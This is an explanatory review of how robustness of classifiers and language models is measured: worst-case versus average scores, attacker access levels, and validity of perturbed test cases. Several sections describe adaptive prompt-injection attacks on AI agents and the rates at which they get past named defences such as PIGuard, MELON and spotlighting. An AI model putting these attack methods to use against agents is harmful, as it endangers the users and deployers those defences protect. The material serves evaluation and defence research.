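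Robey and colleagues compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Perturbations could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The table shows results for three of their models, in percent. Adversarial training uses the most harmful perturbations a search can find. Probabilistically robust learning, their proposed method, draws perturbations at random and concentrates on the most harmful share of them.

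| Training | Clean images | Average over random noise | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | Worst case found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The standard model scores higher than the adversarially trained one at a 5% tolerance but lower at 1%. The probabilistically robust model scores highest of the three at every tolerance, but a deliberate search breaks it on more than 99% of the images. Harmful perturbations are so rare among the possible ones that random sampling seldom finds them, while the search nearly always finds one. A good score even at a 1% tolerance is therefore almost no evidence that a model is protected against an attacker.

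The result also depends on which inputs the tester counts. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 image classifiers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) exclude every image that the model mislabels without noise, because they don't consider a consistently wrong answer robust. Under mild random noise, their standard model then averages 97.6% and an adversarially trained one 99.6%. They conclude that adversarial training improves average robustness "for free", though they acknowledge that accuracy on clean images drops from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by its robustness score gives roughly the share of all images that it labels correctly under noise, which is 92.6% for the standard model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. With noise four times as strong, the adversarially trained model scores higher on both measures.

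Testing a limited number of variants also can't establish whether an input meets the tolerance. *Get Global Guarantees* criticises the measure for this reason. Suppose an input fails on 2% of all its possible variants, and the tester makes 100 of them and allows one failure. The input will wrongly pass about 40% of the time.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, make the average itself adjustable. They start from the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the model's output is, and compute its *q*-norm over the perturbations:

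*q*-norm = (E[loss^*q*])^(1/*q*).

With *q* = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. Raising *q* gives more weight to large losses, and as *q* goes to infinity only the largest one counts.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so an input with failure rate *p* has a *q*-norm of *p*^(1/*q*). For the input that fails on 1% of variants, the norm is 0.01 for *q* = 1, 0.1 for *q* = 2 and 0.63 for *q* = 10. Rice and colleagues had smoother losses in mind, which also depend on how confident the model was in its mistake.

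Scores between the average and the worst case do not all lie on a single scale. For example, imagine that model A fails on 1% of the variants of every input, while model B fails on every variant of 1% of the inputs and never fails on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 99% | 99% |
| Worst-case score, 100 variants | 36.6% | 99% |
| Mean *q*-norm for *q* = 10 (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.01 |
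| Inputs robust at a 5% tolerance | 100% | 99% |

By the *q*-norm and the worst-case score, model B is far better. By the tolerance measure, model A is slightly better.

For a large *q*, the *q*-norm is also hard to estimate. A few very harmful perturbations supply almost the whole value, and a random sample will probably miss them. Rice and colleagues use a technique called path sampling:

1. They draw the first perturbation from the ordinary distribution.
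2. They draw later ones from distributions weighted by loss^*t*, with *t* rising in equal steps from 0 to *q*, so that harmful perturbations become more and more likely. Each draw starts from the previous perturbation.
3. They take the geometric mean of all the losses along the way.

This works because the logarithm of the *q*-norm equals the average of the logarithm of the loss over that whole path.

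On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with *q* = 100, random sampling estimated the loss at 1.15 and path sampling at 2.72. Rice and colleagues treat the higher figure as more accurate because random draws miss the large losses. The ranking of models again changed with *q*. The standard model had a lower loss than an adversarially trained model at *q* = 1 (0.45 against 0.73) but a higher loss at *q* = 10 (0.84 against 0.73). Path sampling also worked for rotated, rescaled and cropped images, where it took random steps because it had no gradient to follow. A tester could adapt this random-step version to typing errors most easily, though Rice and colleagues did not test any text.

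Robey and colleagues object that a value of *q* has no clear connection to the robustness it stands for. This seems right for deployers, since a manager can decide that one failure in twenty is acceptable but is unlikely to have a view on whether *q* should be 10 or 100.

A tail average is easier to interpret. It is the mean over the worst few percent of cases, and it comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. For the input that fails on 1% of its variants, the worst 5% of variants contain all the failures, so the failure rate among them is 20%. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harm from language models, compares models mainly by their mean risk over the worst 5% of prompts. This figure reflects both how bad the bad cases are and how many there are.

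### How hard is it to find a failure?

A worst-case score can hide a defender's progress. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input. Its worst-case score would still be zero, the same as with no defence, because a strong search would find one of the remaining 1%.

They propose a measure called adversarial sparsity, which is higher when harmful perturbations are harder to find. In one version, the tester shifts every colour value in an image up or down at random by the maximum amount, then lets a search reverse the shift on a few randomly chosen values. The sparsity is the number of values the search must control before it can make the model fail, averaged over 100 random starting patterns. It was about 57 of the image's 3,072 values for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 277 for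 one with standard adversarial training.

Olivier and Raj then measured three older defences that clean up an image before the model sees it. All three score zero in the worst case. Feature squeezing barely raised the sparsity, to 60. Spatial smoothing raised it to 78 and JPEG compression to 81, so these two had removed some of the harmful perturbations, but they also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than ten points. None of the three helped against a second type of noise, in which the limit applies to the total size of the change rather than to the change in each value.

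The measure works best if harmful perturbations are scattered. If they fill exactly one half of the space of possible perturbations, the sparsity is zero when measured from half of the starting patterns and can be large from many others, so the average is a poor indication of how many perturbations are harmful. Olivier and Raj tested only images. For text, a tester might let the search edit a few randomly chosen words and count how many it needs to find a harmful edit.

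### When there is no correct label

Most of these measures require the answer to every variant to be marked correct or incorrect. If the output is free text or an agent's work, a judge can mark it acceptable or unacceptable instead, and the formulas stay the same. But a request for advice may have many good answers and no agreed way to mark them. The tester can then measure only how much the answer changes when the prompt changes.

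Many models answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one answer from before a change to the prompt with one from after it isn't enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one. They turn each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, so that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" have nearly the same representation. They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of similarities among the original answers with the distribution of similarities between original and new answers. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches a fixed maximum when they don't overlap.

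To check whether the difference is due to chance, the method repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and counts how often these groups differ by at least as much as the real ones did. If this rarely happens, the change to the prompt probably had an effect. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it can miss differences that the numerical representation doesn't capture, and it registers a change whether the answers get better or worse.

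Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a measure that works token by token. The tester fixes a reference answer of *T* tokens, usually the model's own answer to the original prompt *x*. At each step *t*, the model gets the reference answer up to that point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, once with the original prompt and once with a changed prompt *x*′. The distance between the prompts is the mean divergence over the steps:

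*D*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*T*) Σₜ JS(*p*ₜ(· | *x*), *p*ₜ(· | *x*′)).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The robustness score takes the most damaging change within a permitted distance of each prompt, and averages over the prompts:

*R* = E[1 − max *D*(*x*, *x*′)].

So the score is a worst case over variants but an average over the tokens of the answer, and this averaging is a serious weakness. Suppose that at the decisive word the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 with the original prompt, but 0.5 each with the changed prompt. The divergence at that step is about 0.15. If the answer has ten tokens and the other nine are unaffected, *D* is 0.015 and the robustness score is 0.985, although the model is now as likely to advise "no" as "yes". In a 100-token answer, even a complete switch from "yes" to "no" would lower the score only to 0.99. Testers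 who use this measure should also report the largest divergence at any single step.

Maloyan notes that the result depends on the reference answer and how the tester obtains it, so these have to stay the same when comparing models. The measure also doesn't account for whether the original answer was good. The same is true of the thesis's companion measure for labels, which is based only on whether nearby inputs get the same decision as the original, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score on both.

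### Choosing by the cost of a failure

When a shop's assistant serves customers who make typing errors and can easily ask again, failures are frequent but do little harm. The shop mainly needs to know how many to expect, which it can work out from the average score, weighted by the deployment distribution. But the average doesn't show whether asking again will help. A customer who retypes the question will almost certainly get a proper answer from model A, whereas one customer in a hundred will never get one from model B. A tolerance measure can identify such cases if the shop sets it generously, for example by counting the inputs that fail on more than half of their variants.

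For a filter that faces patient attackers, the main score should be the worst case rather than the average. If an abuse filter behaved like RoBERTa on the misspelled film reviews, about one misspelled post in ten would get through on average, but in the worst case about two thirds of the messages would get through within a hundred tries. The tester should set the number of tries to what an attacker could realistically make, and publish it with the score. Sparsity is more useful to the filter's developers, who want to know whether a defence that still fails has at least made the attacker's job harder.

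Some failures are so serious that one is too many, such as an agent emptying a customer's bank account. If this happens once in a million requests and the bank handles ten million, the repeated-trial formula gives a 99.995% chance that it will happen at least once. The average score would still round to 100%, and a test with 100 random variants would have only a 0.01% chance of catching the problem. A tolerance of 1% would be far too high. Even SHARP's tail average could dilute such a failure, because the worst 5% of 10,000 prompts includes 500 prompts. The bank should search deliberately for the worst case and treat a single confirmed failure as a reason to act, whatever the score.

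With randomly generated variants, the tester doesn't have to settle on a score before the run. It is enough to record how many variants of each input failed. The average and the tolerance measure follow directly from those counts, and so does the worst-case score for any smaller number of tries. If *c* of an input's *m* variants failed, the chance that *k* of them picked at random include no failure is

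C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. A review with nine failures in 100 variants would survive five tries with a probability of 62%, and twenty tries with a probability of 12%. A site that locks an account after five rejected posts can therefore use the same test results as one that never locks anybody out.

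## How much access to the model should the test assume?

The calculation with nine failures in 100 variants assumes that a program alters text at random. A program can find harmful changes sooner if it uses information from the model, and the access level determines how much it may use. Chen and colleagues built three access levels into RobTest.

### The three levels, step by step

A rule-based program runs the model only after finishing a variant, to check whether the model fails on it. For typing errors, the program picks words at random, corrupts a letter in each, and stops at the chosen perturbation degree.

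A score-based program first finds out which words matter to the model:

1. It runs the model on the original text and records the model's confidence in its answer.
2. It hides one word, runs the model again and records how far the confidence changes. It does this for every word in turn.
3. It ranks the words by the size of that change.
4. It perturbs the highest-ranked words until it reaches the perturbation degree.

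Suppose a classifier is 98% confident that the review of the romantic comedy is positive. Its confidence falls to 88% when "smart" is hidden and to 93% when "playful" is hidden, but stays at 98% when "watch" is hidden. The program will misspell "smart" first and probably leave "watch" unchanged.

RobTest chooses the changes by greedy search, which keeps the best change found at each step and never undoes it. Greedy search is quick, but it can miss two changes that cause the model to make an error only in combination.

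A gradient-based program ranks the words by looking inside the model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The gradient at the original text can be misleading, because a classifier that is already almost certain barely reacts to small changes, even in the word that convinced it. RobTest therefore uses integrated gradients. The program starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, moves towards the real text in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way. For a word with representation *x*ᵢ and baseline *x*′ᵢ,

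importance of word *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path,

where *F* is the model's confidence in its answer. The importances add up to the difference in confidence between the real text and the baseline. If confidence rises from 50% to 98%, the method divides those 48 points among the words. The program then perturbs the most important words, as the score-based program does.

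The published code (*RobTest*, on GitHub under the account thunlp) also lists a "decision" mode. In attack research, this usually means that the attacking program receives only the model's final answers but can use them to adjust its next attempt. Most outsiders using a deployed product have this level of access.

### Should the tester know more than an attacker would?

One argument is that a test should assume only the access a real attacker would have. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter doesn't see its confidence scores, so a test that uses them may count failures this person would never find. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a prompt injection benchmark, follows this reasoning. Its simulated attacker can place text where an agent will read it and see whether the attack worked, but knows nothing about the agent's internals or which defence it has.

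The opposing argument is that testers usually own the model, so they should use all the access they have. Chen and colleagues take this view, but concede that gradients can require too much computation for very large models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, and attackers may spend years on a product that its developer tested for a week. Extra access partly makes up for the developer's shorter time.

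A test with an outsider's access estimates how often a particular kind of attacker would succeed today, while a test with full access looks for any weakness within the permitted changes, whether or not an outsider could find it. If a competent search with full access finds no weakness, that is better evidence of security than a failed search by a simulated outsider. But when it does find one, the developer still doesn't know whether an outsider could.

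A developer can test both with an outsider's access and with full access to the model. If attacks succeed 2% of the time with an outsider's access and 60% with full access, the product's safety depends heavily on attackers not getting full access. That may be tolerable for a shop's AI assistant but not for an agent that can move money.

Neither argument applies to ordinary users. A rule-based test with realistic errors imitates them best. Score-based tests put errors where they do the most harm, so their average result is too pessimistic a forecast of what ordinary users will experience.

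### More access can find fewer failures

A tester with more access can always ignore the extra information, so the best possible test with confidence scores must be at least as good at finding failures as the best one without them. In RobTest's worst-case results, however, the test without confidence scores did better. For an attacker's typing errors at a degree of 0.05, the score-based test gave the smaller RoBERTa model a lower average (71.7% against 90.1%) but a higher worst-case score (66.3% against 35.5%), which means the test without confidence scores found at least one failure in nearly twice as many reviews.

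Chen and colleagues attribute this to the score-based program's narrower search, which fits the numbers. In the score-based test, 33.7% of reviews have at least one failure and 28.3% of all variants fail, so reviews with any failures fail on about 84% of their variants on average, compared with about 15% in the rule-based test. The score-based variants of a review are apparently so alike that they tend to succeed or fail together, so making a hundred of them adds little to making one.

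This calculation assumes that both metrics were computed on the same variants, which is doubtful. For two kinds of perturbation on news articles at the same degree, the smaller model's score-based worst case is higher than its average, which would be impossible if the variants were the same.

On film reviews, the reversal appears in nine of the ten perturbation tests that have a score-based version. (RobTest's typing, look-alike and sound-alike changes each have separate tests for users and attackers.) The exception is the distraction test, where the score-based program gives the lower score on both the average (86.1% against 94.7%) and the worst case (69.6% against 84.4%). This also fits the explanation, because a program that only adds text doesn't have to limit its changes to a few important words.

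A direct test of the explanation would keep the number of variants fixed and change how many words the score-based program may alter. If the narrow search is the cause, the worst-case score should fall as the program is allowed to alter the top two words, then the top five, then all of them. The tester should also count the distinct variants each program makes, because there are a limited number of ways to misspell two words in a short review.

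A tester who wants the worst case can pool the variants from both programs. The pooled worst-case score will be at most 35.5%, and lower if the score-based program caused an error on any review where the rule-based one didn't.

### What gradients add

In a pilot experiment, Chen and colleagues found no advantage in using gradients to rank words, and left gradients out of their main experiments. They published no figures for the pilot. The result isn't surprising, because hiding each word in turn already gives a good idea of which words matter, and their program used gradients only for ranking. Gradients can also indicate which replacement is likely to do the most harm, but the pilot didn't test that use.

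Gradients are very effective for attacking image models, because a program can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. In text, the program must replace one word or token with another, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a change poorly. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. But their gradient method succeeded 96% of the time against one defence that adds protective text to the prompt, almost as often as a method that learned from trial and error (98%).

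Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared attacks on agents with and without access to the model's gradients. They used 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal in simulated banking, travel and office software. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a gradient-based search succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search in which another language model wrote and revised the attack using only the agent's responses and actions succeeded 45.2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient search being unstable with a reasonable amount of computing. The text-only search also had help from GPT-5, a far more capable model than its target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients.

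### How strong is a "strong" test?

Even on images, gradient access doesn't guarantee a thorough search. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. It tested them on up to nine image classifiers and allowed each implementation at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

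To rank the implementations, they plot the model's accuracy against the permitted size of the change. A better attack makes accuracy fall sooner and so leaves a smaller area under the curve. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any implementation found. An implementation's optimality is

(*B* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*\*),

where *A* is the area under its own curve, *A*\* is the area for the ideal attack, and *B* is the area if accuracy never fell at all. If *B* is 9, *A*\* is 4 and *A* is 5, the optimality is 4/5, or 80%. The final ranking averages this figure over the models.

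The original version of APGD, a well-known attack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs under a limit on the total change to the pixels. The version in the ART library had about 26%. Its default setting restarted the search five times instead of once, and the restarts used up the permitted passes. The ART version still fooled the models on 98.8% of images when the size of the change didn't matter, so a tester who looked only at that success rate would have missed the problem. But the original version did worse than another library's version on the larger ImageNet photographs under a different limit, with an optimality of 36.2% compared with 95.9%.

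No implementation reached 100%, so each one missed some smaller changes that others found. The ideal attack is only the best of those tested, so even smaller harmful changes may exist. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, but its main lesson, that a good score may come from a poor testing program rather than a robust model, also applies to text. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against using ready-made attack code without checking it, especially when a regulator will rely on the result.

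Two checks take little effort. The tester can first run the program on an undefended model, where it should succeed easily. The tester can also compare the program's worst-case score with that from a test with less access. If the test with more access gives the model the better score, as in RobTest, its search has missed failures.

### Deployed language models

The same levels exist for language models, though the people who have them differ more.

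| Access | What the tester can use | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | fixed rules or a fixed list of prompts | anyone |
| Final output | the model's text and, for an agent, its actions | customers and outside attackers |
| Scores | the probabilities of possible next tokens | the developer, and customers if the service reveals them |
| Full | gradients, internal states and the model's parameters | the developer, and anyone if the model is open-weight |

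Anybody can download an open-weight model, so its deployer has to assume that attackers have full access to it. With a closed model, attackers might prepare an attack on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, attacks prepared on small open models did not work on GPT-5. A text-only search aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, and achieved about 30% of its goals at least once in four independent attempts. Keeping the model closed therefore gave some protection, but not against attackers who could query it directly.

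Outside evaluators often have no more access to a model than customers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes output-only access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators lack time and background information. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

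Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators access only to outputs for minor updates and full access for models with a large jump in abilities. They acknowledge that wider access could expose trade secrets or help someone get around the safeguards. To limit these risks, they suggest a controlled interface that lets evaluators run tests on the model's internals without receiving its parameters. They write about tests for dangerous abilities, but their reasoning also applies to robustness tests, because an evaluator who sees only outputs can easily miss a weakness.

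### Fixed and adaptive tests

The access level determines what the tester can see, but the tester chooses separately whether to use that information to adapt the test to the particular model and defence. In a fixed test, the tester uses the same list of attacks on every system, while in an adaptive test, the tester revises the attacks after seeing how the system responds. A tester can adapt even if the only information is whether each attack worked.

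Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but under the adaptive tests the rate was above 90% for most of them. Ma and colleagues used a much weaker simulated attacker, which got only six rounds of revision for each goal and learned only how often each version worked. The table compares fixed and adaptive attack success rates, in percent, for some of the defences in these studies.

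| Study | Defence | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, which marks off text by source | as low as 1 | above 95 |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on sample attacks | 2 | 96 |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 0.0 | 4.6 |
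| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | DataFilter, a language model that removes instructions | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | DRIFT, which restricts the agent to planned actions | 2.6 | 6.4 |

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on Qwen3-4B, where the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive testing is still patchy for web-browsing agents.

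A low attack success rate on a fixed test can also come from the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' study succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent. The tester needs a result for the undefended model to tell the difference.

Some defences held up in that study. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted text, so rewording an attack does little to help the attacker if their rules are right. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to do its ordinary work more than any other defence. ROPE comes from some of the same researchers as the benchmark, so an independent test of it would be useful.

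These comparisons don't isolate the effect of access. Nasr and colleagues often gave their attacks large amounts of computing as well as feedback from the defence, and chose whichever method seemed likeliest to work. Two narrower experiments changed mainly what the attacker knew, and they disagree:

- Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions. The success rate was 76% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when it knew exactly how the defence worked.
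- Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt against PIGuard had failed and gave it the filter's internal scores. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They explain that the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that was less effective at redirecting the agent.

More knowledge helped one search and hindered the other. The evidence for adaptive testing is stronger, because several groups have found large gaps between adaptive and fixed tests, using different methods and models. Adaptive tests can still miss failures that fixed ones find. In a few of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than fixed ones because each new attack had to differ from those it started from. A tester can avoid this by running the fixed attacks too and counting a goal as achieved if either kind succeeds.

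Automatic adaptive tests also miss failures that people find. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. Their automatic search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The participants had far more chances than the program, but a popular product will also face hundreds of people. A low success rate in an automatic test of such a product is a reason to bring in human testers before release, even if the program had full access to the model.

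## Are the generated test cases valid, and how should harder ones be weighted?

A failure is evidence against the model only if the test's expected answer is still correct after the text changes. BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" in a positive review, but the test still expected "positive", so it marked a classifier wrong for answering "negative". Chen and colleagues count a variant as valid only if it keeps the original label and the meaning of the words that determine that label. Another attack changed the opening of the same review to "I screw the way that it read chances", which doesn't keep the meaning, and it's hard to say what the label should be.

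Invalid variants lower the worst-case score far more than the average. If each input has 100 variants and 1% of all variants, scattered at random, reverse the right answer, a perfect classifier gets an average score of 99% but a worst-case score of only 36.6%. A tester who reports the worst case therefore needs a much lower rate of invalid variants than one who reports the average.

### What RobTest's annotators accepted

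Three annotators saw each original text, its variant and the label, and decided by majority vote whether the variant was valid. They accepted an average of 25.5% of the contextual variants, 20.0% of the synonym variants and 31.5% of those with typing errors. The table gives most of the percentages that Chen and colleagues published for each perturbation degree, each based on 50 variants.

| Kind of change | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
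|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, attacker | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Typing errors, user | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Sound-alike spelling, attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Synonym | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Contextual | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| Inflection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Rebuilt sentence | – | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 98 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 64 |

The averages for contextual and synonym variants are the means of the last four columns, and the average for typing errors is within half a point of the corresponding mean. The 31.5% therefore includes texts with 80 character edits per 100 characters, which hardly anyone could read. At the low degrees typical of real typing, nearly all the misspelled variants were valid. However, the annotators rejected more than half of the synonym and contextual variants even at a degree of 0.05.

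All the annotated variants had fooled the model. A variant whose right answer has changed is especially likely to "fool" a good model, so the share of valid cases among all variants is probably higher than the table suggests. To correct a score, though, the tester needs the share of valid cases among failures. If 10% of synonym variants fail, and annotators accept 44% of a sample of those failures as valid, then about 4.4% of all synonym variants are valid failures. The worst-case score can't be corrected this way, because the tester has to check each failed input's variants for at least one valid failure.

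More altered texts count as valid when people only have to name the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants whether each review was positive or negative, and the answers matched the expected label for 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the untouched ones. For BERT-Attack, the method behind RobTest's contextual variants, the figure was 71.1%, compared with the 25.5% that RobTest's annotators accepted. RobTest's annotators also required the meaning to stay the same, while participants choosing between two labels would be right half the time by guessing. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, close to what guessing would give.

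People building a fixed benchmark can discard most of the variants they generate. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) discarded about 90% of the generated film reviews. Of the examples that reached human checkers, it dropped around 30–40% because people disagreed about the answer and another 20–30% because the answer had changed. People can't check every variant when an automatic test makes 100,000 per degree, so most toolkits filter them automatically.

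### Similarity, grammar and perplexity

A similarity filter turns both texts into lists of numbers and keeps the variant if the two lists are close enough, usually by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A grammar filter rejects variants that contain new errors. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(token *t* | the tokens before it)),

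and the filter rejects variants with a high value.

None of these quantities establishes whether a test case is valid. Chen and colleagues give the example of the same review with two typos, "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". A real user could easily write this, and its meaning is intact, but a similarity or perplexity filter may reject it as unnatural. Replacing "love" with "hate" reverses the meaning but leaves the sentence grammatical and fluent. A single threshold for all kinds of change can therefore reject the valid variant and accept the invalid one.

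Thresholds work better when the tester sets them for one kind of change, using people's judgments. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that substitute synonyms. One of these, TextFooler, had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved meaning. They set the thresholds where the average answer was about 4 ("agree"), which meant requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts. They also added a grammar checker.

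On short film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The success rate was 52.9% without the word threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker, so the grammar checker contributed very little. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning. But thresholds this strict must also exclude some valid variants, so the drop can't all be due to removing invalid ones. The same checks would be useless for typing errors, because a grammar checker flags almost any misspelling.

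A loose filter can also make an attack's search method look better than it is. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same filters, the older one succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

Grammar checkers don't agree with people about grammar. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought 40.6% of the altered reviews contained newly introduced errors, whereas the LanguageTool checker found errors in only 17.7%. As the number of changed words rose, the checker found more errors but people reported fewer.

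### Perturbation degree as a substitute for a filter

Chen and colleagues propose using the perturbation degree instead, assuming that a text with fewer changes is more likely to be valid. To compare it with the three filters, they used each method to sort variants into five levels of predicted validity and averaged the human verdicts at each level. With perturbation degree, the verdicts improved fairly steadily from the lowest level to the highest, while the filters gave an inconsistent trend.

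The table of human verdicts supports the assumption within most kinds of change. Excluding rebuilt sentences, which have no figure at 0.05, the average share of valid variants falls from 88% at a degree of 0.05 to 61% at 0.8. But the differences between kinds are larger. Sound-alike spellings at 0.8 are valid more than twice as often as synonyms at 0.05, so a tester can't judge validity well from the degree alone.

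One reason is that the degree does not depend on which word changed. In a review of twenty words, swapping "love" for "hate" has a degree of 0.05, the lowest that RobTest uses. For rebuilt and added sentences, RobTest calculates the degree from the same measurement as the similarity filter it criticises.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether people chose the expected label, but larger changes made the meaning less clear and less faithful to the original. These findings fit RobTest's results better than they first appear to, because RobTest's annotators judged meaning as well as the label. They suggest that the degree predicts garbled text better than it predicts reversed answers, which do the most damage to a score.

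### The weighted final score

RobTest doesn't reject variants above a certain degree. It calculates a score at each degree and combines the scores, with less weight on the higher degrees. If θ₁ is the score at the highest degree and θₙ the score at the lowest, then *V*₁ = θ₁ and

*V*ₜ = β*V*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ, for *t* = 2, …, *n*.

The last value, *V*ₙ, is the final score. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5, so each step averages the running value with the next score. For the smaller RoBERTa model with an attacker's typing errors, the rule-based worst-case scores from a degree of 0.6 down to 0.05 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1, 13.5 and 35.5. The running value starts at 0.1 and then becomes 0.1, 0.15, 0.28, 1.19, 7.34 and 21.42, which matches the published 21.4.

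The table shows how much weight each degree gets for three values of β, in percent.

| Degree | Score | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.2 |
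| **Final score** | | **30.6** | **21.4** | **9.6** |

In the RobTest paper's printed formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily changed inputs. The paper's text states the opposite, and describes emphasis on these inputs as essential for high-stakes uses. A bank that followed the text and chose a β of 0.2 to be strict would report a score of 30.6, while 0.8 would have given it 9.6. Anyone who uses the score should check the weights rather than rely on the description.

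There is a smaller discrepancy in the starting value. For the average score in the same test, the formula gives 83.1, but the paper reports 82.7, which is what the calculation gives if it starts from zero instead of from θ₁. The two score-based results also match a start from zero. This hardly matters with β = 0.5, since a model with 100% at every degree would still get 99.2, but with β = 0.8 the same model would get only 79.

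The result also depends on which degrees the tester includes, because the formula uses their order rather than their size. Without the test at 0.05, the final score for typing errors would be 7.3 instead of 21.4.

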